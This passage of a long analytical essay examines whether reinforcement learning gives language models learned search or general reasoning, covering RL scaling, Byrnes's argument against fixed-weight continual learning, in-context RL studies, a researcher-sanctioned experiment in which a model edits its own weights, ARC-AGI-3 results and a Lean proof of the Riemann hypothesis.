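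Reinforcement learning can improve on this, because checks that catch real errors lead to more reward. But it doesn't remove all the useless text, because a pointless second check in a successful answer gets as much credit as the steps that mattered. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished R1 model sometimes reasons at excessive length about simple questions. In one example that Xiang and colleagues examined, a Gemini model solved a problem correctly and then solved it again from the beginning. A second solution can be a sensible precaution, so we would need tests like those for the 24 puzzle to show that the repeated text was useless.

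This weakens any argument that infers more search from longer reasoning alone. The added length in R1-Zero's answers probably includes useful exploration, extra calculation and some padding, and counting words like "wait" can't distinguish them.

### What happens with more of it

Almost all the experiments above used models with 70 billion parameters or fewer and relatively little reinforcement learning. Leading developers now train on a much larger scale. In December 2026, Lambert wrote that "on balance RL now uses more compute than pre-training" and that big runs cover about a million environments. An environment is a task together with whatever the model needs to attempt it and receive a score. R1-Zero produced about 5 million answers during its training, while Beam made more than 100 million attempts at its tasks. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that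 pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%.

A model can have a high ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining without having had much reinforcement learning. Inkling 2 Small's ratio is about four to one, mainly because its pretraining was so short. Its reinforcement learning used about 0.44 million GPU-hours, compared with 0.14 million for DeepSeek-R1 and around 7 million, on much faster chips, for Beam.

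In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that spending more on reinforcement learning would bring poor returns. In charts that OpenAI had published for o1, letting the model use 100 times as much computation on each question raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved the score only about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Later figures for o3, the next model in the series, fitted the same pattern.

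Ord thought the early gains had seemed to need little extra computation because reinforcement learning was such a small part of the total. If it uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computation to match the improvement between successive generations of GPT, and expected the gains that needed little extra computation to run out soon after GPT-5.

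Developers have since passed the point where the two costs are equal, so reinforcement learning is no longer nearly free. The forecast of slower progress has been less accurate, because models have kept improving quickly. Ord may have read the charts correctly, but they described one company's methods on one mathematics competition. Extending those curves to AI progress in general assumed that the methods would stay much the same. Developers have changed the algorithms, tasks and starting models since then, though spending figures don't show how much each change contributed.

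In Ord's analysis, when OpenAI first turned a base model into a reasoning model, training improved its answers somewhat even at a fixed length. A larger gain came from the model's new ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. This is consistent with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning teaches a model to search in text, since searching is one way to use a long chain productively. It is equally consistent with the model having learned to carry out long calculations without losing its place.

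### Assembling a deliberate reasoner

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of training could lead to general reasoning. He uses psychology's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In Nesov's view, more pretraining strengthens a model's System 1, and training on long reasoning, of the kind that produced o1 and R1, might then assemble a working System 2 that applies to problems in general. System 2 therefore wouldn't have to emerge fully formed from running System 1 repeatedly.

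Nesov adds that the result wouldn't need to be complete, because a model good enough to work on AI training could fix some of its own remaining weaknesses. If it couldn't solve a problem, it could prepare a set of practice tasks, run reinforcement learning on them, and try the problem again with the new weights. Nesov calls this a crutch to use while models can't learn continually from experience.

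The argument is about what long chains of thought could support, and Nesov says it isn't a forecast. Scaling alone can work only if long chains have enough capacity for general reasoning, and nobody knows how much scale it would take. One commenter accepted that this might happen but saw no strong reason to expect it.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that an idealised transformer has the capacity for this kind of reasoning if its chain of thought is long enough. R1-Zero and the experiments with hard-to-reach problems show that reward can combine habits that appear only occasionally into a much more dependable method. It is less clear whether the resulting method is general. Yue and colleagues found narrower coverage after training on a few kinds of problem, and Gan and Isola's random changes produced specialists. Training in a million different environments should favour methods that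 work across many tasks, for the same reason that variety favoured search in the toy model, but none of these studies tested models trained that way.

A model can use RLVR to train itself on a new problem only if it can invent related tasks, check the answers automatically, and sometimes succeed. It can often do all three in mathematics and programming. But if a problem requires an idea unlike any the model already has, every attempt might fail, leaving no successful attempts to reinforce.

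## Can a model with fixed weights learn new concepts as people do?

When a problem requires an unfamiliar idea, people can learn it, sometimes over months or years. In 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that a language model with fixed weights can't do the same, however it was trained. If Byrnes is right, an inner optimiser in such a model could search only among ideas the model had learned in training, and the model would fail the new-concepts test.

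### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes sets a demanding standard for "real" continual learning. A chatbot that records a user's favourite colour in a database has gained information, but not a new way of thinking. Byrnes's examples are AlphaZero playing a million games against itself and a person spending 20 years in a new career. Both keep building on what they have learned, and both work out things that nobody showed them. Byrnes thinks no set of notes could let a 15-year-old replace a 35-year-old expert.

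The argument has four steps:

1. Learning on this scale takes a huge number of steps that build on one another. A deep Q-network, the Atari-playing program from 2013, adjusts its weights millions of times on the way from random play to expert play.
2. In practice, the only way to find out where such a process leads is to run it, with real changes to the weights.
3. A model with frozen weights has only its activations and its context to work with, so it can't run the process.
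4. How the model got its weights makes no difference. Neither imitation nor RLVR can teach a frozen network to do what a frozen network can't do.

Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to imitate a deep Q-network as the network learns the game Breakout from scratch. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it play another 10 million moves. The Q-network might keep improving over that many moves, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not improve beyond the play it was trained on. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could keep improving, because it would search every possible program, including the Q-network's own learning program. Training a transformer searches only what a transformer can compute with fixed weights, and finds the closest match to the Q-network's play.

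The claim that nobody can skip the steps holds only in practice. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, an idealised transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any feasible computation, including another network's weight updates. Byrnes accepts this but thinks it has no practical importance. One update to a network with a million weights can change a million numbers, so writing it out would take about a million tokens even at one token per number. A million updates would take a trillion tokens. A frozen model could therefore learn on this scale only if it found a way to reach the same knowledge in far fewer tokens.

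Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a forward pass can imitate a few steps of gradient descent, and Byrnes thinks future models with fixed weights might match what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute. He doubts they could match what the group could do if sealed away for 100 years, when it might invent whole new fields. Most human reasoning takes longer than a minute and much less than a century, so the hypothesis could still be true even if Byrnes is right about both cases.

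Byrnes's original post was mainly about imitation, and Byrnes later admitted moving loosely between several claims. One commenter suggested that the argument really applied to transformers, because their limited serial depth restricts them however they learned. A network with a large recurrent state could in principle update that state millions of times. Byrnes agreed that a hidden state of a billion numbers could replace a billion weights, but doubted that training would ever find such an arrangement, or that it could run without being enormously inefficient. So removing the limit on depth wouldn't settle the disagreement.

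### Reading the textbook afresh

Byrnes applies this argument in the linear algebra experiment, where a frozen language model has only the textbooks in its prompt to learn from. One of the books might say that a row operation on a matrix has the same effect as multiplying by an elementary matrix. To a reader who knows none of these terms, the sentence connects one meaningless thing to another. Byrnes argues that the model has a single forward pass to understand the books well enough to write a useful token. For the next token it has one more pass with the same weights, and the books are no more familiar than before. The same is true of its own notes, because they are also about things it doesn't understand.

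Unlike a model's fixed weights, a student's brain would change during learning, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week might make sense by the tenth. Having the finished notes on the first day wouldn't save the student much time. Textbooks are notes of this kind, and owning them isn't enough to make someone a mathematician.

The model can draw on the stored results of earlier columns, so it does not process the books entirely afresh each time. If the columns for chapter 1 have formed some representation of a matrix by layer 8, the columns for chapter 5 can use it from layer 9 upwards. The model can therefore build new concepts on earlier ones, but only as far as its number of layers allows.

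If each new concept took eight layers to build on the last, a 100-layer model could build about twelve in one pass. The real number may be lower. Judging by its answers to Subramani's questions, GPT-6 Astra can link only four or five facts before its first word, and it already knew those facts.

### Can notes carry an insight back?

The main reply in the discussion was that a model can write down what its upper layers have computed, and its lower layers can then start from that result.

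Take the matrix that turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y*). It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. A model that had never come across the word "eigenvector" could find this out with ordinary arithmetic and note that the matrix triples anything along one diagonal and leaves the other alone. Suppose it then has to apply the matrix ten times to (2, 0). Since (2, 0) is (1, 1) plus (1, −1), the answer is

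$$3^{10}(1,1)+(1,-1)=(59{,}050,\ 59{,}048).$$

Without the note, the model would have to work through ten rounds of multiplication. The note contains only familiar words, so the next pass can use it immediately.

Byrnes replies that good textbooks already contain explanations like this, and that a chain of thought only makes the textbook longer. Byrnes claims that no text could explain eigenvectors, in a single pass, to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The example above doesn't refute this, because it uses only one fact about one matrix.

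The commenter who defended notes thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write better ones than a textbook author would. Training could favour using analogies that suit the model's own early layers, writing several explanations of the same idea, and looking for another explanation when one doesn't help. Another commenter added that longer training tasks increase the pressure to learn during the task. But the first commenter conceded that current models are bad at this, and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to build the ability. Developers might need a learning algorithm designed for the purpose.

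Both sides accept that a single forward pass and written tokens have limits. They disagree about whether a model can keep translating new concepts into terms it grasps immediately, even when those concepts depend on many others. With practice, a person can use an idea quickly wherever it comes up, but a model relying on a note can do this only if the note is quick to understand. If every concept needed notes on three others, tracing an idea down six levels could involve 3⁶ = 729 notes, although many would be repeats. The case for notes therefore depends on the model finding a shorter explanation that replaces most of them.

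Another participant questioned whether the weights need to encode an understanding of the subject. The weights could contain a general rule for learning, while the activations hold what the model has learned so far. RL² works this way, since its weights contain nothing about the specific slot machines it is playing. That seems the best answer to the point about fresh eyes, but a slot-machine player has to remember only a few numbers. Linear algebra is a large structure of connected ideas, and nobody has shown that a language model can build such a structure in its activations.

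A final reply was that AI research might not need many new concepts. A model could make a great deal of progress by recombining the well-developed ideas of statistics, machine learning and software engineering. Byrnes may agree, having argued in the same discussion that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do a day's programming task without learning anything new. Some of the mathematical results of 2026 might also have been possible without learning anything new. This makes the new-concepts test less important for predicting what AI will achieve, but it doesn't show that a model can pass the test.

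### Models that have never seen the subject

Byrnes's own evidence is indirect. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and language models do worse on private codebases full of conventions that aren't on the internet. Both observations fit the argument, but they also have ordinary explanations. Putting knowledge in the weights means it doesn't have to be supplied again in every conversation, and new employees also find it hard to work on an undocumented codebase.

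Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) came closest to the linear algebra experiment in *LittleLearner*. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages to exclude anything that American schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are about 11. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on the remaining 88 billion tokens, and a control model of the same design on unfiltered text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the restricted model answered that it was a cat with two faces.

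The researchers then tried to teach the restricted model more advanced mathematics by putting three worked examples for each topic in its prompt. These examples helped slightly with mathematics up to Grade 5 and not at all beyond it. Written explanations didn't change the model's accuracy or how it answered. Making the model larger didn't help much either. Versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters all scored close to the minimum on Grade 8 problems.

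These results are what Byrnes would expect, but they don't show that fixed weights were the obstacle. Li and colleagues also changed the weights, first by training the model on worked examples from elementary school and then by reinforcement learning. This improved its elementary mathematics but helped only modestly with later grades, even when the reinforcement-learning problems included advanced material. So the model failed to learn much advanced mathematics whether its weights were fixed or changed. It was also small, and may have ignored explanations because it understood text poorly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this size may be worse at learning from a prompt than the best models.

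Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, removed far more knowledge of the modern world by training a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. They then put a few Python programs in its prompt and asked it to write new ones, giving it 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting success, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

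Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, which is plausible. But people knew about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, so the model was probably applying an old idea in new notation. Models trained this way improved slowly at the task as they got larger. Some later material had also leaked into the training text, since the model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany. This leak makes the model's successes slightly less impressive and makes it harder to attribute its failures to a complete lack of later knowledge.

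In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on arithmetic in which the symbols had different meanings in every sequence. The networks could tell what a symbol stood for only from how it combined with the others, but they still learned to do this well. This suggests that a sentence relating unknown terms can be useful to a network with fixed weights. However, the networks had trained on many sequences with the same kind of algebraic structure, so they only had to work out which symbol played which role. A student of linear algebra also has to learn what the roles are.

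In a large study, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that learning from prompts meets the mathematical definition of learning but relies on prior knowledge and the examples provided. That description fits all three experiments, in which the models could do something new with a prompt when they already had most of the ideas they needed.

### Copying another learner

Byrnes's claim about imitation seems to conflict with a well-known DeepMind result. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that a transformer could learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm from records of one running.

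They first ran a conventional learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded its whole history on each, from early failures to eventual success. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action by minimising

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where *n* numbers the tasks, $a_t$ is the action the learner took at step *t*, $o_t$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}$ is its history up to then. This quantity is low when the transformer gives a high probability to what the learner really did, whether or not that was sensible. Because the learner gets better over time, predicting it well requires the transformer to predict improvement.

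In one task, an agent had to find a goal in a dark room of nine by nine squares. It knew its own position but not the goal's, and had 20 moves per attempt before it was returned to the centre. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next on goals chosen for the test. It became nearly perfect only when its context was long enough to cover two to four attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve.

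*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* and an earlier forum post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, are both sceptical of this result. The earlier post points out that the room has only 81 possible goals and the goal stays put between attempts. Once the agent has found the goal, the context contains its location. The agent can walk straight there next time, since even the corner squares are only eight moves from the centre. A rule such as "wander until you find a reward, then go back to where it was" would be enough. The post also argues that training on expert play didn't work because experts always reached the goal, so the transformer never saw what to do after a failure.

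This criticism is convincing for the dark room, and nearly as convincing for a harder version with a hidden key and a hidden door. That version has 6,561 possible tasks, and the transformer did well on many it had never seen, but it only had to remember two places in each. The criticism is less convincing for the result from ten slot machines. In training, the odd-numbered machines were the likely winners 95% of the time, but in the test the even-numbered ones were. The transformer did almost as well as the standard strategy it had copied, while networks trained by RL² did much worse. The transformer had evidently learned to respond to the payouts instead of favouring the odd-numbered machines. So it had learned a learning algorithm, though a simple one, much like the counter in the earlier example.

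Laskin and colleagues also found that the transformer learned faster than the algorithm it had copied. Byrnes doesn't think this speed shows that a model has learned how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to discover a video-game boss's weak point might beat the boss on their own second try without having learned how to find weak points. Byrnes proposes a better test: end the recorded histories before the original algorithm has mastered the task, and see whether the transformer goes on to do better than anything it saw. Laskin and colleagues didn't report such a test, and their original algorithm reached a slightly higher final score than the transformer.

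One commenter suggested that a later system had passed. Its developers had scrambled the inputs and actions of one task to create many variations, and the trained agent's scores rose much faster than its teacher's. The commenter later conceded that the graph didn't show the agent beating the best play in its training data. Byrnes concluded that nobody had ever demonstrated the kind of in-context reinforcement learning that matters, in which a model discovers complicated strategies it has never seen.

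That claim seems fair for systems that imitate a teacher, but too strong for those that train on reward. The Adaptive Agents Team's agent solved unfamiliar tasks by experimenting, although only in one kind of world. The evidence from these small agents supports learning within a familiar family of tasks, but doesn't yet show the open-ended learning that Byrnes describes.

### Rewards in the prompt

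Language models can also improve from rewards in their prompts without any special training for it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a task, scored its answer, and then repeated the task with all its earlier answers and scores in the prompt. The score was the only feedback. In one version, they alternated between instructing the model to give an answer different from all its earlier ones and instructing it to give the best answer it could using the successful ones. In another, the model chose which of the two to do.

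The answers improved over successive rounds on the 24 puzzle, creative writing and simulated science tasks. The method did better than others in which the model criticised its own work in words. Performance fell when the researchers removed the scores or shortened the record of earlier attempts, so the model was using both. For the puzzle and the writing, the model scored its own answers, so it had no new information from outside and could improve only by making better use of its own judgement.

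Outside code does some of this learning by storing the attempts and putting them back in the prompt. But the model works out what to change when it reads the scores and writes something better, so its response to the record is a form of learned learning. Over several rounds, the process also looks like a search, with the answers as candidates and the scores as their evaluation.

This is still far from learning in Byrnes's sense. Someone who makes 24 on the fifth try has solved a puzzle without acquiring a new concept. Song and colleagues also review earlier work in which language models did worse than simple algorithms at slot-machine problems, even with help such as a summary of each machine's results. The ability seems strongest where the model already knows a lot about the subject, which again suggests that the model is drawing on ideas it already has.

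### Changing the weights after all

If a model can't learn enough with fixed weights, developers can let the weights change. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build a system capable of real continual learning, and that it will contain code that updates weights. Such a system would be much more capable, but it wouldn't necessarily support the hypothesis. If outside code runs gradient descent on a model during use, the base optimiser is still running, and the model doesn't need an inner one.

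Test-time training continues to adjust some of the weights by gradient descent while the model is in use, often on the text the model is reading. Programmers choose the objective and the update rule. One study compared ways to keep models learning by turning standard tests into sequences in which new subjects appeared and old facts went out of date. Methods that compress the context, including a form of test-time training, made models more efficient but did little to help them learn new tasks. Continued reinforcement learning worked best when facts changed, although noisy rewards could misdirect the training.

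Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, replaces the long series of updates with a single step. A separate network reads a document and produces an adapter, a small addition to the language model's weights. The adapter changes a weight matrix *W* to *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. If *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, an adapter of width 8 has 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in *W*.

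The separate network has learned to predict roughly what gradient descent would have done, so it contains a learned learning algorithm. But it isn't part of the language model, and its developers trained it for this one purpose. Its speed may be a weakness if Byrnes is right that new concepts have to build on one another, because a network that writes an adapter in one pass has a limited number of layers to process the document. The system might overcome this limit by processing the document again with its new weights and producing another adapter, and one commenter proposed applying learned updates repeatedly like this. Byrnes considered the existing version a clever idea but not real continual learning.

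A group of models could also work in a larger loop, developing ideas in text, keeping the good ones and training on them, somewhat like Nesov's proposal for models that prepare their own practice tasks. Byrnes says this would count as continual learning if it worked, because the weights would change, but doubts that a closed group of language models could come up with useful new concepts this way. When a commenter pointed to a recent system that did mathematics in a similar loop, Byrnes replied that it relied on a computer program to check its proofs, whereas human mathematicians had managed without one. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the loop would fail, since people also rely on outside checks, such as experiments and other people's objections.

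Fan, He and colleagues came closest to having a model run its own weight updates in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). That November, they gave a language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a programming environment that blocked gradient descent. In each session, the model could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, either to compare edited and unedited versions or to examine its activations.

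The model's main problem was that many of its answers never finished. In one case it repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. To help with edits, the researchers supplied a function that computes

$$W-\alpha\,u u^{\top}W,$$

where *u* is a direction in the model's activations and α is a fraction. This weakens whatever the matrix *W* writes in that direction. If it would have written (3, 4), *u* is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, it now writes (1.5, 4). A model that finds a direction associated with repetition can therefore turn it down and leave everything else alone.

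The model's best edit, made in the last of eight sessions, raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, from about 57% to 64%, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. In five of the sessions, the model abandoned its edits after a test on reserved problems. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or severely damaged their own performance. The 9-billion-parameter model kept an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

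The model does much of the optimisation here. It proposes edits, uses outside code to test them and decides which to keep, so the session is a search with explicit candidates and an explicit evaluation. The researchers supplied the goal, the diagnosis of unfinished answers and a convenient way to make changes. As with other agents instructed to raise a score, this is learned search without clear evidence of a mesa-objective.

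The edit repaired the model by making it more likely to finish its answers. The model already knew enough mathematics to solve more of the problems. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar repair, in which an agent of the same size found a habit that wasted about a third of its steps on some tasks and weakened it by changing one attention layer. Removing a bad habit is much easier than adding a network of new ideas, because the model needs to find only one direction to weaken.

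Fan and colleagues also started every session from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. To meet Byrnes's challenge, a model would have to write one new concept into its weights, use it to understand the next, and continue until it could answer questions whose answers aren't in the textbooks.

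## How human-like is the reasoning, and what produces it?

By late 2026, language models could solve very long problems and quickly learn the rules of unfamiliar games. They did much worse when they had to judge an idea they couldn't test, and nobody had shown that they could pass the new-concepts test. None of these results alone shows that a model contains an inner optimiser, because models might perform this well by imitating human reasoning or by relying on searches that developers run outside the model.

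### Long problems

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed it.

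No model could have recited this proof, so it is much better evidence for the long-chain test than a competition problem is. But fewer steps had to follow one another than its length suggests. Large parts of a proof can be independent, and a version posted five days later had only 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original number. The proof is also partly a human achievement. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

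The evaluation organisation METR measures long tasks more systematically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

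A longer horizon could mean that a model makes fewer mistakes or that it recovers from more of them. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate. With a one-hour horizon, it has a 50% chance of failing in any given hour. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance is about 2.5%. Some sceptics argued in 2025 that new models were improving by making fewer errors, and that no model got better at a task while working on it, whereas a person who fails at a step often learns how to do it. A longer horizon doesn't show whether they were right, because good recovery also lowers the rate at which tasks fail.

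### Judgement without a checker

We can learn less about self-correction from the Riemann proof, because Lean finds the errors. Tasks without an automatic check are more informative, but their results conflict.

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared the model with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts and found that it used computation 2.3 times as efficiently. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would reach 60% about one time in thirty. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer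 models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A model that picks a poor experiment can use the result to choose a better one next, but a model comparing two proposals has only its own judgment. METR's results fit this pattern. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real office tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

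Choosing which evidence to collect may be a separate skill from reasoning about it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) describes a task that separates the two by having people and models first choose evidence, then use it to make a decision. With long reasoning, the models' beliefs changed over time much as people's did. Their use of evidence improved greatly, but their choice of it improved only modestly. This counts slightly against the idea that long reasoning consists mainly of planning, because a planner should be good at working out which observation would help most. The *TasteVal* result suggests that newer models have improved at this, at least in a field their developers care about.

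### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a nearly pure test of fast learning. It puts a model in small turn-based puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. When it came out in March 2026, the best models could hardly play. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%.

Scores then rose very quickly. They also depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The September scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

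| Model | Reported in | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. This passes the fast-learning test for games of this kind. It is less clear how unfamiliar the games still were by then, since anyone can play some of them online and developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

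ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how well models play, but not whether they learn the way people do. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people learn directly, using recordings of 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. Objects appeared as plain coloured squares, so players had to discover by experiment which were keys, enemies or exits. Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games through text descriptions, with their weights fixed and their earlier reasoning still in the prompt.

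The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Botos and colleagues compared each system's distribution of learning times with people's, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.28, while two conventional reinforcement-learning agents scored above 3 because they needed far more practice. People still solved more levels overall, at 75% compared with 65% for the best model and 11% for the worst.

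The wins after the first are more revealing. Someone who has worked out the rules can usually win again by a shorter route. People's later wins took a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models replayed their first winning route, including its detours, even when their written reasoning had included a shorter one. A system that searched for a good plan each time should have taken the shorter route. This replaying was less common in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so the finding may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

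The brain-scan results are easy to overinterpret. The researchers gave the models the same game situations that people had seen, recorded the models' activations, and used them to predict activity in people's brains. The predictions were about ten times as good as those from the reinforcement-learning agents, but still weak. The best correlations were between about 0.07 and 0.10, and a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation. Interactive play also makes it hard to estimate the highest correlation possible given the noise in the scans.

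More importantly, the match didn't reflect planning. The researchers recorded the models' activations before the models had written anything. Cutting the game history to a tenth of its length made little difference to the match, and neither did adding hints about how such games work. The model that best predicted brain activity also wasn't the best player. Botos and colleagues conclude that the models and the brain represent the current situation in somewhat similar ways, and that the experiment didn't capture learning or planning. The experiment is therefore not evidence that the models contain a human-like planner.

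### Were the new proofs new ideas?

A proof of a famous conjecture wouldn't by itself settle the new-concepts test, even though great problems have often needed new mathematics. A proof checker confirms only that each step follows, not that the proof contains an idea mathematicians will want to use again.

So far, mathematicians have said more about what the proofs mean for their profession than about the concepts in them. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge as feeling "a loss of a principal guiding light", but also as hoping that something far greater is beginning across science. The original proof was more than 250,000 pages long and had no conventional paper to explain it, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. Two months earlier, in *A Severe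 Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians really want.

A difficult proof can still contain a good idea. One could look for new concepts among the definitions in the Lean code. Many later results should rely on a useful new concept, and removing it should make their proofs much longer. The short version is the better place to look, because better concepts, as well as the removal of repetition, may have helped make it so much shorter.

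Even a clear example would meet only part of the test. Claude began with most of human number theory in its weights, whereas the linear algebra experiment would start with a model whose training data contained no linear algebra. Byrnes accepts that a language model might invent a concept when it already has all the ingredients, and doubts only that it could keep building on it for months with its weights fixed. ARC-AGI's organisers also think this ability remains untested. Faisal reports that they plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require models to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

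### Imitation

Byrnes thinks language models get most of their power from imitation. When a situation resembles others in its training data, a model does what people did next. This can work even in mathematics competitions, where problems are supposed to be original, because tens of thousands of them have been published with solutions and they draw on a limited number of techniques. Byrnes thinks human brains instead get most of their power from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world.

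If imitation is the main explanation, performance should fall as problems become less like anything people have written, including work developers have paid experts to write. Byrnes gives the example of a strange programming language that someone spends a year designing and never puts online. Byrnes guesses that a coding model would be worse at using the language than the person who designed it.

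The example is useful because it specifies in advance what would count as unfamiliar. Without such a specification, imitation can explain any success, since a new problem always resembles some old one in some way. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence against the theory. Its games were new and came without instructions, yet a model needed fewer actions than the median person on almost every level, which wouldn't be expected if it only copied typical human play. Some puzzles of this sort can also be solved without imitating human text. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored about 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with static puzzles. The best systems scored around 90%, though, so pretraining on human text probably helps a great deal.

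Imitation and learned search are also compatible. In Byrnes's account of the competition problems, a model may try twenty approaches before one works. That is a search, even if the model learned from people both the approaches and the habit of trying several. So imitation mainly explains where the procedure came from and doesn't rule out an inner optimiser that runs in text.

### Search from outside

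Developers can also get good results by building a search around a model instead of relying on the model to do the searching. They can sample thousands of answers, have teams of agents work on different approaches, and use a program to reject the failures. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does this for ARC-AGI-2. Independent agents each write programs that might produce the right pattern and test them in separate workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. A programmer designed the arrangement that generates the candidate answers and does some of the evaluation.

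If outside search explains most of the performance, models should be strong where a program can easily tell good answers from bad ones, and much weaker elsewhere. The gap between the Riemann proof and the *TASTE* results fits this pattern. This isn't decisive, because reinforcement learning also works best where answers are easy to check, so a model that had learned to search on its own would have been trained mostly on the same kinds of problem.

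A better test is to remove the outside help and see how well the model still reasons. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness altered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 percentage points, but the harness doesn't seem to supply the reasoning. The provider adapter, as described, doesn't suggest or rate moves. It mainly stops the software from discarding the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Once Sol could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

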